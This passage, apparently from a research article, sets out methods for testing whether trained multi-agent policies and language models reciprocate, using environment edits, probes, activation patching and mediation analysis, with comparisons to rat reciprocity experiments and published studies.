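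These results suggest that predictions about other vehicles influence the policy's plan. However, the outcome is a change in a probe's output rather than in how the vehicle drove. The figure would also be more informative if compared with the rate for random directions, which was surprisingly high in Sokoban. Finally, the policy's input covers only one moment at a time, so it responds to where other vehicles are and has no memory of how they have behaved.

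Still, the two kinds of edit complement each other. Removing vehicles showed that the policies depended on them, but not how. The internal edit tested one specific way the vehicles might influence the policies.

### Unfamiliar histories and hidden causes

An edited history may be unlike anything in the policy's training. If every partner in training eventually cooperated, ten defections in a row may produce behaviour that training never shaped. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, for example, paired each pricing algorithm with a scripted rival that kept its price high until the algorithm undercut it, and then charged the competitive price for ever. Within four rounds, 77% of the algorithms had undercut the rival. They interpret this as a failure to respond to a rival that punishes. But as exploration fades in training, the algorithms rarely encounter prices far from their usual ones. The starting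 prices in this test were probably unfamiliar to many of them, and undercutting may have been an untrained reaction.

Experimenters can reduce this problem by taking kind and hostile histories from training games, or by using earlier versions of the policy as partners. They can also vary the number of defections in small steps. If the policy's cooperation falls steadily from no defections to three, the result does not depend on its behaviour after an extreme history. A sudden change only at ten defections is more suspect.

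Even a large effect in familiar histories does not identify the internal variable that produces it. A policy could store its partner's average contribution, count recent defections or track something else that changes with the partner's behaviour, such as the policy's own earnings. These policies can have the same $\Delta(s)$ in every history the experimenter tries. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to look inside the network, for example by activation patching with a pair of state-matched histories as the source and base.

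## What would show that a policy reciprocates

Editing a partner's behaviour can show that a policy responds to it, and overwriting part of the hidden state can show which internal variable carries the response. To claim that a policy reciprocates by using a variable that a probe has decoded, researchers need both kinds of evidence. Together they should establish four things:

- The policy treats a partner differently after a different history, even when the present state of the game is the same.
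- The difference is aimed at the partner whose conduct changed, not at everyone the policy meets.
- The policy leaves the partner better off after a kind history than after a hostile one.
- The history affects the action through the internal variable that the probe names.

A policy reciprocates if it meets every condition before the last, regardless of how its network works, and editing the environment is enough to test this. Similarly, in research on animals, Schweinfurth and Call (2019) define reciprocal interactions in *Reciprocity* as exchanges of goods and services that depend on each other, without assuming a particular mechanism. The last condition concerns the mechanism, so testing it requires intervening on the network.

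Experimenters should measure kindness by the partner's payoff, because actions that look the same can help or harm the partner. In Gathering, an agent walking towards its partner may be about to leave it some apples or to take them. In the two-player public-goods game with ten tokens, a full contribution gives the partner 7.5 tokens. A reciprocator that contributes fully 96% of the time after a kind history and 4% of the time after a hostile one therefore gives the partner an average of 6.9 tokens more per round after the kind history. For the exploiter described earlier, the figure is −6.9.

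### Other explanations for the same behaviour

Several policies that don't reciprocate can look as if they do in ordinary play. The table gives a test for each.

| Rival explanation | Test | A reciprocator | The rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperation** | The partner starts to defect | Gives less | Gives as much as before |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | Force the agent to defect once while its partner cooperates | Cooperates again | Keeps defecting |
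| **Imitation** | Make helping the partner require a different action from the partner's own | Takes the action that helps | Copies the partner |
| **Reaction to the resource level** | Reset resources after a kind or hostile history | Still treats the partners differently | Treats them alike |
| **Kindness to anyone after being helped** | Keep the total help received the same, and change who gave it | Favours the partner that helped | Treats both alike |
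| **A convention from joint training** | Use an unfamiliar partner with scripted behaviour | Adjusts to what the partner does | Follows its routine |

*Win-stay, lose-shift* is a strategy that repeats its last move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. In the prisoner's dilemma, 5 and 3 count as good, and 1 and 0 as bad. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* describes its simple training partners by five numbers: the probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes. Both tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift can be written this way. Suppose both cooperate in the first round. Their later moves are:

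| Last round | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| **Agent cooperated, partner defected** | Defect | Defect |
| **Agent defected, partner cooperated** | Cooperate | Defect |
| **Both defected** | Defect | Cooperate |

The strategies differ only after the agent's own defection, so an experimenter who never makes the agent defect can't tell them apart. Averaging over the agent's own moves is also misleading. If the agent has just cooperated, cooperation by the partner raises the cooperation rate of win-stay, lose-shift from 0 to 1, but if the agent has just defected, it lowers the rate from 1 to 0. If the agent's last move is cooperation in half of the test histories and defection in the other half, the average effect is zero, although the policy responds to its partner every time. Researchers should therefore report the effect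 separately for histories that end in the agent's cooperation and those that end in its defection.

The pattern of play alone can sometimes rule out tit-for-tat. Two tit-for-tat players that open with the same move repeat it forever, and if they open with different moves they take turns defecting. They never switch together between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Lorè and colleagues observed this joint switching in language models playing without messages. In the game Snowdrift, both copies of Qwen changed their action every round in 583 of 600 matches, and in 88% of those they switched together. Each agent's move was then the opposite of both its partner's previous move and its own, so only an edit to the partner's move could show whether the agents were responding to each other or just alternating.

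Imitation is harder to separate from reciprocity in matrix games, because the agent and its partner help each other with the same action. One solution is to give each player two buttons and randomize, separately for each player, which one helps the other player. If training includes both assignments, a reciprocator should learn to press the button that helps, whereas an imitator would press the one its partner pressed. Researchers have run similar tests on animals. According to Schweinfurth and Call, rats repay help with a different action from the one they received and also exchange grooming for food, which is hard to explain as copying.

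Biologists call helping anyone after being helped *generalised reciprocity*, and helping the individual who helped *direct reciprocity*. Kettler, Schweinfurth and Taborsky (2021), in *Rats show direct reciprocity when interacting with multiple partners*, designed an experiment to distinguish the two. Each of 24 rats met four unfamiliar partners on four consecutive days. In one condition, the first three partners pulled a stick that delivered food to the rat and the fourth did not. In the other, only the fourth did. On the fifth day, the rat could deliver food to one of the four. A rat that followed its most recent experience would have delivered more food in the second condition than in the first, whichever partner it faced.

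Of the 24 rats, 21 gave more to the partner that had fed them than to the one that had not. In the researchers' statistical model, a partner that had helped before received about 2.7 times as much, while the behaviour of the latest partner made no clear difference. However, Kettler and colleagues had chosen the most active pullers from training as helpful partners and the least active as unhelpful ones, so the rats may have responded partly to some other trait of the active animals. With artificial agents, experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly assigning kind and hostile scripts to partners that look different.

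For a policy with two recognisable partners, A and B, the corresponding measure is

$$D = P(\text{cooperate with A} \mid \text{A kind, B hostile}) - P(\text{cooperate with A} \mid \text{A hostile, B kind})$$

The policy receives the same total help in both cases, so $D$ is zero if it responds only to the total. The experimenter also has to vary which partner the policy met last, so that the most recent experience doesn't determine the result. A positive $D$ could still come from a simple association between a partner's colour and good outcomes. A bystander control addresses this by having A present when a third party provides the help. Schweinfurth and Call describe such a test, in which rats did not repay a partner that had only been present when they received food.

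Agents may also rely on what a partner has done to others, which is *indirect reciprocity*. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) studied it in a game where one agent at a time can donate to another after seeing its reputation. In one version, each donor meets each recipient only once, so past behaviour can matter only through reputation. To test direct reciprocity, an experimenter would instead let partners meet repeatedly and hide what they did to anyone else. In every setting that required a response to context, the standard learning algorithms that Lin and colleagues tried settled on constant behaviour, such as always giving or never giving. A high rate of giving in such a game therefore does not show that an agent takes reputations into account.

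If a policy stops responding to history when paired with an unfamiliar partner, it may have learned a convention that works only with the partners it trained with, or the new partner's behaviour may be too unusual for it to classify as kind or hostile. Pairing the policy with both scripted partners and agents from other training runs would help distinguish these explanations. A policy that responds only to familiar partners may still reciprocate with them, but any claim of reciprocity should then be limited to those partners.

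### Attitudes, calculations and mere symmetry

Even a policy that passes all these tests may not keep the record that a researcher has probed for. Biologists have faced the same problem. As *Symmetry-based reciprocity* recounts, Brosnan and de Waal proposed three mechanisms that could make help between two animals go both ways:

- *Symmetry-based reciprocity* comes from a trait that both animals share. For example, two animals that spend much time near each other, and tend to help whoever is near, will help each other without keeping any record.
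- *Attitudinal reciprocity* requires only a rough impression of the partner, such as "was nice last time".
- *Calculated reciprocity* depends on how much help the partner has given over a series of encounters.

Schweinfurth and Call treat symmetry as a by-product rather than a form of reciprocity. It also fails the standard used here, because the partner's past conduct does not affect the behavior. Symmetry could easily arise between copies of one policy. If the game places two copies near the same patch of apples, and the policy shares apples with whoever is close, each will seem to repay the other.

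Two histories of the ten-token game can distinguish the three mechanisms. The partner gives 10, 10, 10 and then 0 in the first history, and 0, 0, 0 and then 10 in the second. A policy that responds to the partner's average gift will give more after the first history, where the average is 7.5 rather than 2.5, while one that responds to the latest gift will give more after the second. A policy that responds only to a shared trait, such as closeness, will give the same amount after both if the experimenter keeps that trait fixed.

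In ordinary play, a partner's average contribution usually predicts its last contribution and vice versa. A probe for the average may therefore do well on a policy with an attitudinal rule, even though changing only the encoded average would not change the policy's actions. Researchers might then conclude that the policy ignores its partner, when it actually reciprocates based on the partner's last move. They should also patch the last move before drawing that conclusion.

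A graded response doesn't prove that a policy calculates how much to return. Rats were more likely to give food to a partner that had provided banana than to one that had provided carrot, which they like less. Schweinfurth and Call think attitudes explain this best, because the rats relied on the last encounter and the amounts they gave did not match what they had received. Kettler and colleagues later found a moderate correlation (0.49) between the help rats received from cooperative partners and the help they returned. An attitude that varies in strength could produce this correlation, and so could a single hidden unit whose memory fades.

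### How much of the effect runs through the record

Environment edits measure the whole effect of a partner's history, and patching measures how much of that effect one internal variable can reproduce. *Causal mediation analysis* combines the two. In an invented example, a policy cooperates 80% of the time after a kind history and 30% after a hostile one, with everything else in the game the same. The experimenter then runs the hostile history again, replacing only the encoded contribution record with its value from the kind run, and the policy cooperates 65% of the time.

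Let $Y(H, M)$ be the cooperation rate when the policy has gone through history $H$ and the encoded record has the value it normally takes after history $M$. Then

$$\text{total effect} = Y(\text{kind}, \text{kind}) - Y(\text{hostile}, \text{hostile}) = 0.80 - 0.30 = 0.50$$

$$\text{mediated effect} = Y(\text{hostile}, \text{kind}) - Y(\text{hostile}, \text{hostile}) = 0.65 - 0.30 = 0.35$$

The mediated share is $0.35/0.50$, or 70%. Patching a random direction raises cooperation only to 32%, an increase equal to 4% of the total effect. General disturbance is therefore unlikely to explain the result for the contribution record, if the experimenter has tried many random directions of comparable size.

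A share of 0% would mean that patching the record does nothing. Either the history affects the action in some other way, or the experimenter has edited the wrong direction. At 100%, changing the record alone would make the policy act as it does after a kind history. At 70%, the record accounts for most of the difference, and the remaining 0.15 appears only when the rest of the network has also gone through the kind history. The policy might, for example, keep a separate trace of the partner's last move. Shares below 0% and above 100% are possible because one pathway can work against another.

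The share can depend on the direction of the patch. Suppose a policy keeps two records of its partner and cooperates if at least one marks the partner as kind. Patching one "kind" record into the hostile run produces the full effect, a share of 100%. Patching one "hostile" record into the kind run changes nothing, a share of 0%, because the other record still marks the partner as kind. If the policy cooperates only when both records mark the partner as kind, the results are reversed. Researchers should therefore patch in both directions and shouldn't treat a share of 70% as a fixed portion of the policy's reciprocity stored in one place.

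With 200 independent games for each of the three cooperation rates, sampling error would give the mediated share a 95% interval of about 54% to 86%. Reading the action probabilities from the network removes the noise from sampling actions but not the variation between histories. If the total effect is close to zero, the share becomes meaningless, because the total effect is its denominator and a small error there can change the share enormously.

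Two kinds of direction can produce a large mediated effect without encoding a record that the policy uses. One kind acts through an idle pathway, as in the earlier example with a dormant unit. The total effect is then zero, so comparing it with the mediated effect reveals the problem. If the policy also reciprocates by another route, the total effect is no longer zero, and the experimenter must also patch the full values of all the units involved.

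The other is the direction that determines the action. In the earlier example, the policy contributes with probability $\sigma(8u + 8v - 8)$, where $u$ is the partner's average and $v$ the resource level. Its choice depends on the sum of $u$ and $v$, so this direction lies halfway between their axes. At $v = 0.5$, patching it from a game with a generous partner ($u = 0.9$) into one with a stingy partner ($u = 0.1$) raises the contribution rate from 4% to 96%. This is the whole effect of the partner's record, a mediated share of 100%. But the direction combines everything that affects whether the policy contributes, so it reflects the resource level as much as the partner's record.

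A second patch distinguishes the decision direction from $u$. Both runs come from games with the stingy partner, but the source has more resources ($v = 0.9$). Patching the decision direction raises the contribution rate from 4% to 50%, although the partner's record is the same in both games. Patching $u$ alone leaves the rate at 4%. If a direction encodes the partner's record, patching it must therefore change the action when the records differ, but not when only something else differs.

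### What each combination of results means

Probing, environment edits and patching can each succeed or fail, which gives eight combinations. In the table, "history matters" means that the policy treats its partner differently in the same state after a kind history than after a hostile one. "Patch works" means that overwriting the encoded record has a larger effect than comparable random edits.

| Decodable | History matters | Patch works | Verdict |
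|---|---|---|---|
| **Yes** | Yes | Yes | The policy uses the record. It reciprocates if the response is aimed at the right partner and has the right sign. |
| **Yes** | Yes | No | The policy responds to history, perhaps through another variable, or the patch missed the relevant direction. |
| **Yes** | No | Yes | The network can respond to the edit, but the partner's real conduct has no effect in the situations tested. |
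| **Yes** | No | No | The network holds information about the partner, but there is no sign that the policy acts on it. |
| **No** | Yes | Yes | The policy uses a record that the probe cannot read, perhaps because it is nonlinear. |
| **No** | Yes | No | The policy responds to history through something the researchers have not found. |
| **No** | No | Yes | The patch has probably disturbed the network or activated an idle pathway. |
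| **No** | No | No | There is no evidence that the policy tracks its partner or responds to its record. |

The verdicts assume good tests. Each "no" could also come from a test that is too weak, and every verdict applies only to the situations tested.

When history matters but the patch fails, researchers can still conclude that the policy reciprocates if its response has the right sign and target, but they cannot conclude that it uses the decoded variable to do so.

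### Agents with a known answer

A failed patch is more informative if the same procedure succeeds on an agent known to reciprocate. The simplest such *positive control* is a small network with weights set by hand, like the reciprocator that contributes with probability $\sigma(8u - 4)$. The procedure should recover the reciprocator's record and the sign of its response, and it should find the opposite sign for the exploiter. But hand-built networks are much easier to analyse than trained ones because they store the record in a single unit.

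*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* provides a more complex agent with a known rule. The agent learns one cooperative policy and one defecting policy, and a hand-written score decides which of them acts. At each step it calculates a shortfall $\delta_t$: how much less valuable the partner's actual move was to the agent than the move it would expect from a cooperative partner in the same state. The score is

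$$G_t = \max(0,\; G_{t-1} + \delta_t)$$

When $G_t$ exceeds a threshold, the agent defects for a fixed number of steps, resets the score to zero and returns to cooperation. If every defection has a shortfall of 2, every cooperative move has a shortfall of 0 and the threshold is 3, the second defection triggers punishment. Because $\delta_t$ compares moves in the same state, scarce resources alone should not trigger punishment.

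The version without the switch is a useful comparison because it cooperates unconditionally. In a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 3 for mutual cooperation, it earned 0.7 against a standard learner, which earned 3.7. When the agent had the switch, the two players together earned 5.99 out of a possible 6. The agent also seems to retaliate with a different action than the one it is punishing. In a small version of Cleanup where agents can zap each other, the switching agent attempted about 60,000 zaps against a standard learner during training, compared with 31,000 for the unconditional version. The counts varied so much across the five runs that this difference is only suggestive.

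The score $G_t$ lies outside the agent's neural networks, so a probe of those networks may not find it. To use the agent as a control for probing and patching, researchers could train a recurrent network to reproduce its moves. At least where the network does so accurately, they would know which function of the history determines its actions, and could test whether probing and patching recover that function.

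Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, instead put the motive to reciprocate into the training reward. Their agents, called Reciprocators, measure the *value influence* of an action as the difference it makes to another agent's expected return, compared with what the acting agent would do on average. Let $I_t$ be the partner's influence on the Reciprocator and $J_t$ the Reciprocator's influence on the partner. The Reciprocator keeps a balance and earns an extra reward of

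$$B_t = B_{t-1} + I_t - J_t, \qquad r_t^{\text{extra}} = B_{t-1}\,J_t$$

For example, if the balance starts at zero and the partner raises the Reciprocator's expected return by 2 while the Reciprocator raises the partner's by 0.5, the new balance is 1.5. In the next step, the Reciprocator earns an extra reward of 1.5 for an action that raises the partner's return by 1, and loses 1.5 for an action that lowers it by 1. If the partner has done more harm than good, the balance is negative and the Reciprocator earns extra reward for harming the partner.

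These agents may not represent $B_t$, the natural variable to probe for, because the balance enters only the reward and the policy doesn't receive it as an input. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a policy could collect much of the extra reward by reacting to the last round alone. The agents also don't reciprocate at every stage of training. In one run that Zhou and colleagues present as typical, a Reciprocator first learned to play something like tit-for-tat. Once its partner had become predictable, the measured influence of the partner's actions shrank, the extra reward faded and the Reciprocator began to exploit its partner. Cooperation later recovered, and the cycle repeated. Researchers who want a positive control therefore have to choose a saved version of the policy that passes a test with kind and hostile scripted partners.

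The agents in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* are closer to the policies researchers want to understand, because nothing in their reward favours reciprocity. They have a recurrent layer with 128 units and must work out who their partner is from play alone. They cooperate with other learners but mostly defect once they have identified a fixed partner that doesn't play something like tit-for-tat. For example, the best response to an unconditional cooperator is to defect in every round. Because these agents use their partner's history but don't always return cooperation, they are a good test of whether a procedure can tell reciprocity from a well-informed best response. A procedure that looked only for an effect of history would class both as reciprocity.

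A *negative control* should be unable to condition on history. Resetting the same network's hidden state at every step may not be enough, because a policy with no memory could still respond to past actions that the current state reveals. Zhou and colleagues note that the state often reveals them in Coins, a game in which two agents collect coins of their own or the other's colour. The experimenter also has to hide the partner's last move and match the visible state after kind and hostile histories. If the procedure still finds an effect of history, it must contain an error.

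The negative control should also vary its behaviour for reasons unrelated to the partner. Even a poor procedure would correctly classify a policy that always defects as non-reciprocating, because nothing the partner does is likely to change its action. A policy that contributes more when resources are high is a harder test, and the same policy with a working memory is harder still. Researchers could train the version with memory against partners whose generosity never affects the best response. Its hidden state may well contain a record of the partner's behaviour, so testing it would show how often the procedure wrongly classifies stored information as information the policy uses.

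### Strategy, concern and distributed records

One objection to this standard is that it can't show whether a policy cares about its partner. A policy trained on its own reward may return kindness only because doing so increases that reward, as steady cooperation does with a tit-for-tat partner. For example, the proposed explanation for cooperation among the agents trained in mixed pools is that each learned to extort partners that adapt, and that their attempts to extort each other pushed both towards cooperation. Even if patching such an agent's record of its partner's past moves had a large effect, that would not show whether the agent cares about its partner.

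The objection is correct, but it applies to a stronger claim than reciprocity. A partner deciding whether to keep contributing needs to know how the policy will respond, not why. Schweinfurth and Call likewise argue against reserving the word "reciprocity" for animals that weigh gains and losses, since people rarely do so when they return favours.

Researchers can test whether the prospect of future reward explains the response. If a policy can observe that the current round is the last, it can't gain anything by being kind to its partner, so a policy that has learned to reciprocate only for later benefits should defect. If it still rewards kind partners and punishes hostile ones, future reward in that game doesn't explain the difference. The policy may be acting out of concern, or it may have carried over a habit it learned in games with no visible end.

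Another objection is that a network may reciprocate without any single variable for its partner's record. Suppose ten units each store one of the partner's last ten moves, and the policy cooperates with probability 0.3 plus 0.05 for each of those moves that was kind. It cooperates 30% of the time after ten hostile moves and 80% after ten kind ones, as in the mediation example. Patching one unit reproduces only 10% of the effect, while patching all ten reproduces all of it.

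A single direction still exists in this case because the policy responds to the sum of the ten units. In other networks, the response may depend on a nonlinear combination of many units or change from one situation to another, so no single direction can account for it. The policy's behaviour is no less reciprocal, but researchers can claim less about the mechanism. They can report that a set of units or a whole layer carries the effect, along with the mediated share, and leave open how the network encodes the record.

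Partial mediation is also compatible with causal use. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) studies a language model in the repeated prisoner's dilemma using probes, readouts of its activations and the removal of sentences from its written reasoning. On this evidence, it describes internal representations as guiding the model's decisions rather than as their only cause. Measuring the mediated share would make this description more precise by showing how much of the effect of the partner's history the representations can reproduce.

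### The closest tests so far

No published study appears to have carried out all three steps on a policy trained by reinforcement learning in a social dilemma: decoding a partner's record, changing the partner's conduct and patching the record. The closest studies examine language models, and each omits a step that matters for reciprocity.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B on 100 descriptions of a prisoner's dilemma in progress. In half of them, both players had repeatedly defected, and in the other half, the opponent had repeatedly cooperated. A probe distinguished the two kinds of history perfectly at every layer, which is not surprising because each history was uniform. But "defect" was the model's more likely answer in all 100 cases, so its preferred action did not depend on what the opponent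 had done.

Switching off the five attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier text) that focused most on the opponent's past moves changed the probability of cooperation by only 0.041, compared with 0.220 for switching off all the heads in one layer. By contrast, setting the model's activation along a single direction to different values moved the probability of cooperation steadily from 0 to 0.925. Directions extracted by the same method from new prompts had almost no such effect.

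The experiment found a record of the opponent and a direction that controls cooperation, but it did not find a link between them. The direction may only carry the decision, like the direction halfway between the partner's record and the resource level in the example above. To find out whether the opponent's record affects cooperation through this direction, the researchers would have to patch the direction's value from a run with a kind history into a run with a hostile one, then compare the change in cooperation with the total effect of the history.

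Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, came closer to a mediation test. Three language models played repeated two-action games against opponents with fixed strategies. The researchers used linear probes to estimate how often the opponent would choose each action, then used the probes' weights to push the model's activations towards a different opponent strategy. In around 70% of trials, the edit brought the model's play closer to how it played when the opponent really had that strategy. Chance would give 50%. The 70% counts trials with any improvement, so it is not comparable with a mediated share of 70%, which measures the size of the effect.

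The models also made poor use of the information the probes decoded. Choosing the best reply to the decoded strategy would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. But a probe on the raw history predicted the opponent's strategy almost as well as one on the activations, so much of the decoded information may be little more than a count of past moves. The opponents also followed fixed strategies that did not depend on the model's moves. A model could gain nothing later by returning their kindness, so even perfect use of the decoded strategy would have shown good play against a predictable opponent rather than reciprocity.
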